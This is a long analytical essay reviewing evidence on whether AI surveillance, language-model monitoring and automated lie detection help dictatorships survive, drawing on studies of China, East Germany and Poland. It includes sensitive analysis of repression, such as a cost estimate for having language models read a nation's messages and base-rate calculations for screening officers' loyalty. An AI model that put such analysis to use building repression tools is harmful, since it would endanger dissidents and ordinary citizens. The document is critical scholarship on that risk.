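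Nathan studied only one country, so his article can't show that these changes would protect other regimes. China's Communist Party has since weakened the first of his four supports, succession norms, and has stayed in power. China abolished the presidential term limit in March 2018, five months before the agenda appeared, and Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader in 2022. Either succession norms matter less than Nathan thought, or the damage will become visible only when Xi has to be replaced. Dafoe could have used the case to ask whether AI might substitute for such norms.

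Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way put more weight on how a regime begins. In *The Durability of Revolutionary Regimes* (2013), they argued that regimes founded through long, violent and ideological struggle are unusually hard to bring down. Their examples include the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam and Cuba. The struggle destroys rival centres of power such as landowners, churches and the old army. It also produces a disciplined party and security forces whose commanders are less likely to split from the political leaders in a crisis, because they fought alongside them. Levitsky and Way thought this advantage would fade as the founding generation died.

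Their 2013 article relies on comparing selected cases, but a later study supports it with broader data. In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (2020), Jean Lachapelle, Levitsky, Way and Adam Casey examined all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 and found that the revolutionary ones were especially durable. Only about 20 regimes in the sample were revolutionary, and many of those were communist, which makes it hard to separate the effects of revolution from those of communist organisation.

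This research suggests a more precise version of Dafoe's claim, in which AI would make the largest difference to weak regimes. Revolutionary regimes got cohesive elites and loyal security forces from years of war, which an ordinary dictator can't reproduce. If surveillance could detect disloyal officials and machines could replace unreliable soldiers, such a dictator might gain some of the same protection. China and North Korea, the countries that writers on this risk mention most often, would gain less because they already had much of it.

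### The main ways dictatorships end

More recent figures suggest that mass protests have overtaken coups as a threat to dictatorships since the period Svolik studied. In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright reported that coups ended about a third of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, about twice as many as protests did. Of the 44 that fell between 2001 and 2017, coups ended only about 9%, and protests about twice as many. Because 9% of 44 is only four regimes, the size of the change is uncertain.

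Rulers have lost power in different ways since then. In August 2023 the head of Gabon's presidential guard overthrew Ali Bongo, whose family had ruled since 1967. A student-led uprising drove Sheikh Hasina from power in Bangladesh in August 2024, and four months later rebels took Damascus and ended the Assad family's 54-year rule.

A ruler's natural death rarely ends the regime. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. This is consistent with Caplan's argument about succession, which concerns successors who keep power but give up totalitarian aims.

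The table combines these findings with the technologies in the agenda. Its percentages come from different samples, some of rulers and some of regimes, and do not add up to 100.

| How rule ends | How common | Technologies in the agenda that could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 68% of irregular exits by rulers, 1946–2008 (Svolik); about 9% of regime endings, 2001–2017 (Kendall-Taylor and colleagues) | Surveillance and lie detection used on officers; autonomous weapons, if the ruler controls them personally |
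| Elite split | No separate count; a split often leads to a coup or helps an uprising succeed | Surveillance, lie detection and the mapping of social networks, used on officials |
| Popular uprising | 11% of irregular exits by rulers, plus 10% who left under pressure to democratise (Svolik); nearly a fifth of regime endings, 2001–2017 (Kendall-Taylor and colleagues) | Surveillance, network mapping, persuasion and autonomous weapons |
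| Election | Included in the third of rulers who died naturally or left by a recognised procedure (Svolik) | Persuasion; surveillance of opposition parties |
| Foreign war or intervention | 5% of irregular exits by rulers (Svolik) | Autonomous weapons, if they also strengthen the army against foreign forces |
| Ruler's natural death | The regime ended in about 8% of 79 cases, 1946–2014 (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz) | None directly; lie detection might help in choosing an heir |

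Svolik's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each row matters. Coups account for about 45% of all exits by dictators (68% of two-thirds), while uprisings and pressure to democratise together account for about 14%. If each cause acts independently and at a constant rate, removing causes that account for a share *p* of all exits multiplies a ruler's average time in office by 1/(1 − *p*). A technology that completely protected rulers from the population would therefore extend their rule by about 16%, and one that completely protected them from coups would extend it by about 80%.

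The assumption of independence probably makes the first estimate too low. Generals often act because they see that a ruler has lost control of the streets, as Egypt's did in 2011 when they pushed Mubarak out after 18 days of protest. If AI kept protesters at home, it would also prevent some coups. The figures from Kendall-Taylor and colleagues also support a higher estimate, since uprisings now seem to cause a larger share of regime collapses. Dafoe's emphasis on the population is easier to defend for the twenty-first century than for the twentieth, but he would still have needed to explain how a ruler could use the same technologies on his own allies.

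### Did a research agenda need this evidence?

Dafoe's best defence is that he was asking questions for others to answer. GovAI presents the agenda on its website as a framing of the problem with a list of questions that could be pivotal. The paragraph on repression ends by calling for researchers to map the trends, study their consequences and propose safeguards. In section 8, Dafoe named political science and political economy as the fields that study how to govern a society, and wrote that "substantial effort should be spent learning from them and recruiting them". He also said that researchers had neglected to apply these fields to AI.

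This is a good answer to the complaint that Dafoe did not estimate how much AI would extend the life of a dictatorship, since nobody could have done so in 2018. It is a less convincing excuse for the missing references. GovAI's description also says the agenda includes references to relevant published articles, and Dafoe's preface advised readers who wanted more detail to follow the references in each section. Those in section 4.1 cover encrypted data but not coups. The advice in section 8, which is about designing good institutions, would not have helped much either. It directs researchers to work on constitutions, voting and the properties of different political systems, and does not mention the study of how dictators keep power.

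Someone in Dafoe's group noticed the wider problem within months. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, compared the reasons people gave for working on AI risk. The early case, above all in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), was a detailed argument about misaligned AI and a sudden jump in its abilities. Newer arguments concerned misuse, great-power war and competition eroding values. Adamczewski wrote that people had generally made these arguments in less detail, and he thought the dangers they described were rarely existential in scale. According to a note at the top of the post, he had drafted it in February 2019 while working at the Governance of AI Programme. He published it that May without revising it, "despite significant flaws".

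One commenter on the Alignment Forum included robust totalitarian regimes among the risks Adamczewski had discussed, but said it was unclear why these risks were specific to AI, since any important technology might raise them. Radio, telephones and computerised records also helped governments to control people. Showing that AI is different would require comparing its effect on a regime's chance of ending in a given year with the effect of these earlier technologies, or at least explaining which causes of regime failure AI removes that they did not.

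The EA Forum entry on totalitarianism calls the literature on robust totalitarianism very small and cites only Caplan's chapter. That is fair for work that uses the term, but Svolik, Geddes and the others had been studying much the same problem under names such as authoritarian survival and regime breakdown, with data on hundreds of cases.

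## Does AI surveillance help authoritarian rulers stay in power?

AI surveillance probably reduces protest in dictatorships by a modest amount. There is much less evidence that it makes regimes last longer, partly because few researchers have measured that.

Dafoe thought it plausible that people's digital traces would soon reveal enough about them to strengthen governments. Two days after he published the agenda, a city police department in Heilongjiang, China, signed a contract for a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, *AI-tocracy*, 2023). The contract supports his view on the extent of surveillance, but it is harder to establish whether such systems keep rulers in power.

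### The steps from data to deterrence

Dafoe inferred a state's power directly from the information it would have. In practice, a state must complete several steps to prevent an uprising, and each requires separate evidence that the state can do it.

| Step | What the state has to do | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Record what people do, write and say | How much of the population's activity the records cover |
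| Identify | Attach each record to a named person | Error rates on real streets and networks |
| Link | Combine a person's records and contacts to find likely organisers | How many of the people it picks out really are organisers |
| Act early | Detain, warn or obstruct those people before they can organise | Arrests or travel bans that come before planned protests |
| Deter | Make everyone else expect to be caught | Less protest among people whom the police never touched |

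Purchases of cameras and software are evidence only of the first step, or of an official's hope that the others will follow. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes a case that covers the first four steps. Chinese hotels, internet cafés, airports and stations have ID scanners connected to police databases. When a blacklisted petitioner (someone who travels to complain to higher authorities) books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. An official in Sichuan described this to Xu in 2015. The system needs a list, a database and enough officers, but very little AI.

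Deterrence depends on what people believe about surveillance, so it can work even if the technology is poor. Xu suggests that rulers have a reason to publicise a few arrests and hide the rest, because frequent arrests would show how many people oppose them. Arrests can also make the ruler's information worse. People who fear punishment hide their real political opinions, a behaviour political scientists call preference falsification, so a system that reads their messages will collect insincere ones.

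Opponents adapt in other ways too, as Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu argue in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022). Governments decide how much to spend on preventing dissent based on what they expect their opponents to do, and opponents plan around the response they expect from the government. Listing a technology's effects on each side separately therefore can't show which side gains.

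### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* is the strongest study of whether AI itself reduces unrest. Beraja, Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined three sets of Chinese data: 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, nearly three million government purchasing contracts, and the software and export records of 7,837 facial-recognition firms. About 28,000 of the contracts were between these firms and public security agencies.

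They first showed that police buy the technology in response to unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation in a prefecture (an administrative area between a province and a county), purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, the police hired fewer officers, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks.

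Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could show the most unrest in the places with the most AI even if the technology works. The economists used the weather to avoid this problem. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and poor visibility helped predict whether it would also break out in a given prefecture. The economists then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more police AI.

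An extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half where the police had bought AI and cameras together, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, which suggests the result does not simply reflect better-run local government.

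The finding is credible but limited. The main estimate narrowly misses the 5% threshold for statistical significance, though it passes after adjusting for population. Only one in four of the events counted as unrest were protests; the others included public demands and threats. The effect is concentrated in periods when unrest was already likely. By the study's figures, in a calendar quarter with average weather, an extra standard deviation of AI was associated with about 0.15 fewer events per prefecture, compared with an average of 2.4.

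The study measures unrest in parts of China, where the regime survived throughout the period studied, so it can't show whether AI made the regime last longer. Beraja and colleagues write that AI could entrench autocratic government, but add in a footnote that they do not think China's stability comes mainly from AI.

The study also found that firms that won a first police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and some of these were for commercial customers. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. In this industry, at least, demand for repression helped companies innovate, whereas Caplan had argued that a totalitarian state would fall behind freer rivals in science and industry.

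### More arrests and less welfare

Xu studied what rulers do with better information. Xu's theory divides a dictatorship's opponents into radicals, who organise protests, and moderates, who might join them. A ruler who can't tell them apart has to buy off the moderates with benefits that everyone receives, such as healthcare. With better information, the ruler can find the radicals and may prefer to arrest them, which costs less.

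To test this, Xu compared Chinese counties before and after the government introduced two surveillance systems. The first phase of the Golden Shield Project connected population databases, ID checks and internet monitoring. About 40 of some 320 prefectures had finished it by 2005, and Xu estimates that counties in those prefectures then spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. When Xu uses a second method that accounts for the previous year's spending, the estimate is 3.6%. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

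In the second phase, 660 pilot counties and districts received networks of street cameras between 2008 and 2012. Xu used records of 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017 and found about 0.1 extra detentions a year in each pilot county. The average was 0.13, so the number of political prisoners nearly doubled.

After the first phase, annual security spending in the affected counties rose by about 29 million yuan more than elsewhere, while welfare spending rose by about 31 million yuan less. These counties had an estimated 2.4% fewer hospital beds than they would otherwise have had, though Xu found no clear change in the number of school pupils or welfare centres.

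These results support the claim that surveillance helps a state find and detain its opponents, but they do not show that opposition fell, because Xu did not measure protest or regime survival. More detentions could mean that the police got better at finding a fixed number of dissidents, or that more people began to resist.

The detention gap between pilot counties and the rest had also closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Rulers who respond to surveillance by cutting benefits may also depend more on surveillance as a result. A regime that stopped buying off moderates would face more discontented citizens if the technology failed or its opponents learned to evade it.

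### Less protest and longer rule

In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) measured both protest and regime survival. They compared dictatorships around the world from 2001 to 2017 using an index built from experts' ratings of six practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and promoting state-controlled platforms.

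Only one of the six practices is surveillance, and none is specific to AI. A government can get a high score by repeatedly switching off the internet, which needs little technical skill. Eritrea and Tajikistan, for example, scored higher on digital repression than their technical capacity would suggest.

They studied protest by comparing each regime with itself over time. A one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of any protest in the following year by four to six percentage points, from an average of 58%, and reduced the amount of protest by 6% to 10%. In Cambodia, the government responded to mass protests over the 2013 election by temporarily blocking Facebook and creating a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, but the government also used force, so the contribution of the digital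 measures is uncertain.

The results for survival depend on whether regimes are compared with each other or with their own past. Regimes with more digital repression were less likely to collapse than regimes with less. Those scoring one unit higher had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, compared with an average risk of 3.7%. If digital repression caused the whole difference and the risks stayed constant, a one-unit increase would raise average regime life from 27 years to about 42. But the result was not statistically significant in two other standard models. When Frantz and colleagues tested whether a regime became safer as it increased its own digital repression, they found an effect close to zero.

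The second comparison is the fairer test because it controls for lasting differences between countries, such as whether they have a strong ruling party. It is still a weak test because only 41 regimes collapsed during the period, too few to detect a small effect reliably.

The protest figures help explain why the effect on survival might be small. By their count, protests brought down 23% of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017. If digital repression prevented regime-ending protests at the same rate as it prevented years with any protest (roughly 9%), it would reduce the overall risk of collapse by only about 2%, and the average regime would last around six months longer. The gap in survival between high-repression and low-repression regimes is far too large for protest prevention alone to explain. Digital repression may also protect rulers in other ways, or regimes that were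 already secure may use more of it.

Several regimes that ranked near the top for digital repression have fallen to uprisings. Only North Korea and Turkmenistan scored higher than Tunisia under Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali, whom protesters drove out in January 2011. Sudan and Bangladesh were among the 15 highest, and mass protests led to the fall of their rulers in 2019 and 2024. These cases are consistent with digital repression helping rulers survive on average, but they show that even a high level of it doesn't guarantee survival.

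Neither *AI-tocracy* nor Xu's study measured the danger from a ruler's own allies, which Svolik's figures suggest was greater than the danger from the population for most of the twentieth century. Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, similarly criticize research on digital repression in general. Xu suggests that better surveillance could make coups less likely because rulers would rely less on soldiers to put down protests, but leaves this for others to test.

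*How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a review article on digital dictatorship, calls for more comparative work and case studies. The most useful evidence on whether AI surveillance helps rulers stay in power would be data on many regimes over several decades that separated AI surveillance from censorship and internet shutdowns. These data would take years to collect because the technology is new and regimes rarely fall.

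### Resistance to human informants

Older secret police forces have a longer record to study. East Germany's Stasi had about one spy for every 66 citizens, according to a count that Frantz and colleagues cite. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied the Stasi's effects after German reunification. Its district offices differed in how heavily they recruited informants, so the economists could compare neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border.

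People in the more heavily watched counties trusted each other and public institutions less, even years after the Stasi had gone. They also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to work for themselves. The study doesn't measure protest under the regime or how long the regime lasted. Mass protests helped to bring down the East German government in 1989, even though it had one of the densest informant networks ever built. The economic damage also suggests that intensive surveillance could weaken a state competing with richer neighbours.

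*Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (2022), by the political scientists Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski, measures protest in communist Poland. They used declassified records to find out where secret police officers had operated. The police might have sent more officers to rebellious places, so Hager and Krakowski used the assignment of "spy priests", Catholic clergy who worked for the secret police, as a source of variation in surveillance unrelated to local politics.

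Communities under closer surveillance organised more protests but committed less sabotage. Interviews and archives suggested that Poles knew a great deal about the surveillance, which made them angry and gave them a reason to show openly which side they were on. They also suggested that protesters avoided sabotage because they wanted bystanders and the authorities to see that their motives were political. Fear may have discouraged some people, but in this case resistance outweighed it.

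Cameras and software might anger people less than a neighbour who informs on them. Xu later compared the two in an experiment, a national survey and a study of the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion. According to the abstract of a talk in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), both kinds discouraged political participation, but digital surveillance was less intrusive and so could expand without much resistance. If this is right, rulers could get the deterrent effect of the Stasi with less of the hostility found in Poland.

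Public tolerance may depend on what people think the surveillance is for. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, surveyed more than 2,000 Chinese internet users about four forms of digital control, including cameras in public places. They told some respondents that the state was using the technology for purposes such as monitoring the population or repressing particular people. They argue that people weigh the benefits against the risks, and may accept one technology while rejecting another once the risks become more obvious. Surveys in a dictatorship may overstate approval of surveillance, because some respondents will claim to approve out of fear.

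The effect may also wear off. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that constant monitoring makes people follow everyday rules more closely at first, but they gradually get used to it and get a better sense of what they can get away with. Deterrence would then depend on the police continuing to act on what they see.

### How much of China's surveillance relies on people?

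In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that organisation matters more than technology to surveillance in China, the country that writers on this subject cite most often. The Chinese Communist Party has members in workplaces, universities, villages and neighbourhoods, and it can order them to watch people and report on them. The police, other state bodies and local officials divide the work between them, so no single secret police force becomes powerful enough to threaten the leadership.

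Pei estimates that between 0.73% and 1.1% of China's population, perhaps as many as 15 million people, serve as informants. That would be one informant for every 90 to 140 people, not far below the Stasi's density. He extrapolated from numbers that a few dozen local governments had disclosed, so the national total is uncertain. The estimate also doesn't measure how much useful information each informant provides.

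Pei's argument is compatible with *AI-tocracy*. Beraja and colleagues measured what happened when police added facial recognition to an existing organisation, while Pei asks what the whole surveillance system depends on. AI could reduce unrest somewhat further even if informants and officials still did most of the surveillance. The two accounts would conflict if AI could replace those people, but there is little evidence that it can. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer new officers, but the study did not count informants.

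In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen likewise describe the system that grew after 2012 as a merger of digital technology and grassroots organisations. People are especially useful for the later steps in the table. A camera can record someone entering a building, but a person has to know that the meeting inside was political, and a local official or police officer has to visit those who attended.

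### Reading messages with language models

These studies mostly cover the period before 2020, when AI was better at recognising faces than at understanding text. Automated systems could search messages for banned words, but people had to read anything that used irony, slang or indirect language. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can summarise a conversation and identify what it is about, so they could help with the third step, which has depended most on human analysts.

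A rough calculation shows the possible saving. Suppose a country of 50 million people sends 40 messages per person per day, each 15 words long. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read 120,000 words, so the state would need 250,000 full-time readers. The same messages come to about 40 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At 10 US cents per million tokens, a typical price for reading text with a small commercial model in 2025, reading every message once would cost about $4,000 a day. Instructions, storage and repeated checks might multiply that several times, but almost any government could still afford it.

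The calculation assumes that the state can access the messages, which end-to-end encryption is meant to prevent. It also leaves out false alarms and the cost of the officers who would have to investigate them.

There is now direct evidence that people working for governments, or hoping to sell to them, have tried to build such systems. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported in *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* that a security researcher had found an unsecured database of 133,000 examples of Chinese text, prepared for a language model that would flag politically sensitive material. The topics included rural poverty, Taiwan, and complaints about corrupt officials and police. The database's stated purpose was "public opinion work", a term for government censorship and propaganda, but TechCrunch could not establish who had built it.

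OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described other cases in its reports on the misuse of its models. In February 2025, it said it had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to monitor Western social media for posts about protests in China. According to the users' sales material, the tool sent its findings to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The tool appeared to run on other companies' models, including one that Meta had released for anyone to download. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that another user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn about Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China.

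In *The Party's AI* (2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that receives government funding, described Chinese work on models that could monitor public opinion in minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. Earlier systems handled these languages poorly because they had little text to learn from. Better models could extend automated monitoring to groups that Chinese police already watch closely.

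Countries other than China are doing this too. In March 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was developing a language model trained on intercepted Palestinian conversations in Arabic. Israel is a democracy, but most of the people whose calls the unit intercepts can't vote in its elections.

These reports show that the technology exists and that governments want it, but not how widely security services use it, how often it finds real organisers, or whether it reduces protest. *AI-tocracy* can't answer these questions because it studies facial recognition, which works differently from a tool that interprets private conversations.

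### Can other rulers buy the same system?

Many governments besides China's are buying AI surveillance, which could increase the danger to the rest of the world if they can use it effectively. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition firms. They used a bibliography from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, that covers sales of AI surveillance in 75 countries, and added deals from company announcements and news reports.

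In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They did not find this pattern in AI imports from the United States or in China's exports of other advanced technology. The purchases also tended to coincide with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions, but this doesn't prove that the technology caused the decline, because a leader who is already weakening the courts may buy surveillance as part of the same project.

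More than 100,000 documents leaked in September 2025 showed that Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, had supplied internet control systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. The systems could inspect traffic, block tools for evading censorship and trace activity to individual users. Most of these functions don't require advanced AI, but they provide data that a language model could later read.

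Companies in democracies also supply the technology. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that American companies had played a large part in designing and building China's surveillance system. Frantz and colleagues cite reports that private Israeli firms sold spying software to several authoritarian governments, including those of Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Nicaragua.

Frantz and colleagues think buying the technology makes repression much easier for weak states. A dictator once had to recruit, train and arm thousands of loyal agents, but can now import the equipment and train a small group to use it. Pei disagrees, arguing in a 2024 Foreign Affairs article, *Why China Can't Export Its Model of Surveillance*, that other autocracies can buy the hardware but lack the party organisation that makes it work in China.

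The disagreement affects whether AI would help weak dictatorships most. If Pei is right, a ruler without a disciplined party would get recordings and lists of suspects but have too few reliable people to act on them. The studies from China can't settle the question, because the same party governs every prefecture they cover. A good test would compare unrest and regime survival in countries with weak ruling parties before and after they bought these systems.

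## Can AI tell a ruler who is disloyal?

A camera can show a ruler that two of his generals met, but not whether either would join a coup. Dafoe listed lie detection first among the technologies that could enable robust totalitarianism, but did not explain what a ruler would gain from it. The most likely benefit is that it might uncover opinions people hide from a ruler they fear. Existing systems are far too inaccurate to find secret opponents in a whole population, and researchers have mostly tested them on fake reviews, laboratory tasks and game shows. If they became much more accurate, they would help a ruler more against his own officials than against the public.

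### Why fear keeps a ruler ignorant

The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), he argued that a dictator can't know how much support he has among the population or the smaller groups that could depose him. The more power he has over people, the more they fear to criticise him, and the less he can trust their praise. Wintrobe thought dictators therefore use both repression and bought loyalty, paying important supporters more than they could expect under another ruler. This is expensive, partly because a ruler who can't tell loyal supporters from disloyal ones has to overpay both.

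An accurate lie detector would let a ruler stop paying the disloyal, and it might also help him appoint better people. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression raises the stakes for a dictator, who then cares more about loyalty than competence when he chooses subordinates, and so makes worse decisions. If he could test loyalty directly, he could pick the most competent of the loyal candidates, so lie detection could protect a regime from bad policy as well as from coups.

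The term preference falsification comes from another economist, Timur Kuran, who studied how hidden opinions can lead to sudden revolutions. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that open opposition becomes safer as more people join it, so each person will protest only once a certain share of the population, their threshold, is already protesting.

*Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran's article on the revolutions in eastern Europe, gives the example of ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. At first only one person protests, which is 10% of the group, so nobody else joins. Then a bad experience with an official lowers the second person's threshold from 20% to 10%. She joins, which raises the share to 20%, so the third person joins, then the fourth, until nine of the ten are protesting. A ruler who could observe only public behaviour would have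 had almost no warning.

Lie detection would give the ruler only some of the information he needs. It might reveal that nine of the ten dislike him, but not their thresholds, which they may not know themselves. Similarly, an officer who hasn't decided what he would do in a coup isn't lying if he says he is loyal.

Preference falsification also protects rulers, because it keeps their opponents from finding each other. Officers considering a coup have to guess which colleagues would join and which would report them, and a lie detector would make plotting easier for them. As with surveillance, the ruler would gain only if he controlled the technology.

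### From the polygraph to language models

Governments have used polygraphs, which record breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning, to look for disloyalty. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council reviewed the evidence on polygraphs for the Department of Energy, which used them to screen staff with access to nuclear secrets. When examiners asked about a specific incident and the people tested had no training in beating the test, accuracy was well above chance but well below perfection. Screening is harder because the examiner doesn't know what offence to ask about, or whether there was one.

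The Council illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, who all take a fairly accurate test. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, it would also fail 1,598 innocent employees. Requiring stronger signs of deception before failing anyone would reduce that number to 39, but eight of the ten spies would pass. The Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in security screening. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames had passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

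AI systems look for signs of lying in words, faces or voices. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined the results of 3,653 models that classify written or transcribed statements. The average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to a test in which half the statements are lies, so guessing would score 50%. *Leveraging natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model* cites a figure of about 59% for trained forensic professionals. But older methods, in which people score statements by hand against a checklist, reach about 70%.

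Large language models have not improved on this. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Loconte and colleagues estimated that large language models were 78.7% accurate and simpler statistical models were 79.9% accurate. Only 12 of the reports in this comparison tested large language models, and newer models could do better.

Test conditions matter more than the type of model. Of the 289 reports in the wider review, 120 concerned fake reviews, and only 36 used statements that researchers could fully verify. Estimated accuracy was 80.5% for statements from online experiments but 62.0% for those from in-person experiments, with a wide margin of error. An interrogation is more like an in-person experiment. The models also performed poorly when lies were rare or very common. When 90% of statements belonged to one category, average accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% achieved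 by always guessing that category.

Systems that analyse video and sound have trouble with people and settings unlike those in their training data. *DecepGPT* (2026) reports 87.8% accuracy on clips from real trials. When its developers trained the system on two other datasets and tested it on a third, it averaged 60.1%. *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025) reports between 58% and 63% for systems trained on one dataset and tested on clips of a lying game on an American talk show.

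*SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an eighteen-team competition designed to test this weakness. The winners got 71.35% of clips right by turning measurements of facial movement into written descriptions for a language model to analyse. The next two teams got about 57%, and their other scores suggest that their systems put nearly every clip in the same category. The training data included the same collection of trial clips, which has only 121 recordings, labelled as truthful or deceptive based on court outcomes. High scores on that collection may therefore be weak evidence of an ability to detect lies in general.

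An officer who could be shot for disloyalty has a strong reason to rehearse his lies, unlike a contestant in a comedy game, who loses nothing if the audience spots one. A loyal officer under interrogation may also look just as frightened as a disloyal one. A security service could collect better training data than a university, because it can record interrogations and check the answers against phone and travel records. But it would have few proven plotters to learn from, and confessions under torture would lead it to label innocent people as guilty.

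Some officials may want such a tool anyway. In July 2022, according to news reports, a research institute in Hefei, China, posted and then removed a video about software that used facial expressions and brain waves to judge how well Communist Party members had absorbed political education. The video shows interest in testing loyalty but doesn't establish that the software worked.

### False alarms among crowds and officers

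Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the people it looks for are rare enough. Suppose a share *p* of a group is disloyal, and a test catches a share *s* of them but wrongly flags a share *f* of the loyal. The share of flagged people who are disloyal is then *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table applies this formula to an invented population and an invented officer corps.

| Group | Disloyal people caught | Loyal people wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged who are disloyal |
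|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million people, 1,000 plotters | 99% | 1% | about 101,000 | 1% |
| 10 million people, 1,000 plotters | 80% | 20% | about 2 million | 0.04% |
| 1,000 officers, 50 disloyal | 99% | 1% | about 59 | 84% |
| 1,000 officers, 50 disloyal | 80% | 20% | 230 | 17% |

The more accurate test would provide strong evidence against an officer but be nearly useless as evidence against any one citizen, solely because disloyalty is more common among officers (one in 20) than in the population (one in 10,000). Rulers would therefore gain most from accurate tests of their own allies, who Svolik's figures suggest have been the greatest danger to them.

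The less accurate test is still better than the average text-based system, but 190 of the 230 officers it flagged would be loyal. Repeating the test would help if its mistakes were independent, since 46% of the officers who failed twice would then be disloyal. But the same nervous people would probably fail each time, and the same skilled liars would pass.

A ruler who punished everyone the test flagged would lose nearly a fifth of his loyal officers and frighten the others. An officer who expects to be accused whatever he does has less to lose by joining a plot. Stalin's purge of the Red Army in 1937 and 1938 removed three of its five marshals, and the army then fought badly against Finland.

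But even a weak test might help a ruler choose whom to trust. Of the 770 officers who passed the less accurate test, only ten, or 1.3%, would be disloyal. If the ruler picked 20 bodyguard commanders at random from all 1,000 officers, the chance that all 20 were loyal would be about 35%. If he picked them at random from those who had passed, it would be about 77%. He could do this without punishing anyone. However, the most dangerous plotters might also be the best liars, and so more likely to pass the test.

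False alarms also matter less to a government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people. In the first row of the table, a regime that imprisoned everyone the test flagged would catch 990 of the 1,000 plotters. It would hold about 101,000 prisoners. A United Nations inquiry estimated in 2014 that North Korea, with about 25 million people, held a similar number of political prisoners, between 80,000 and 120,000.

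Police can also narrow the search before they use a test. If they tested 5,000 contacts of known plotters, and 500 of these contacts were also plotters, 92% of the people flagged by the more accurate test would be guilty. The base-rate problem is therefore most serious for a regime that does not know whom to suspect.

### Where to set the threshold

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such errors limit what AI can do for any dictator. A system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which the police will act. A high threshold misses opponents, while a low one catches more of them but also more innocent people, who may turn against the regime. Human reviewers can correct some mistakes, but then alerts pile up and the state loses the speed that made AI attractive.

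They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and say that better AI can't remove it, because opponents are rare, people adapt to surveillance and officials manipulate the data. They overstate the first point. Better AI can't make plotters more common, but it could miss fewer of them and wrongly flag fewer loyal people. If a test caught 99% of the plotters in the population of 10 million and wrongly flagged only one loyal person in 100,000, about 91% of those it flagged would be plotters. Published lie detectors are nowhere near that accurate, but the rarity of plotters doesn't rule out a test that is.

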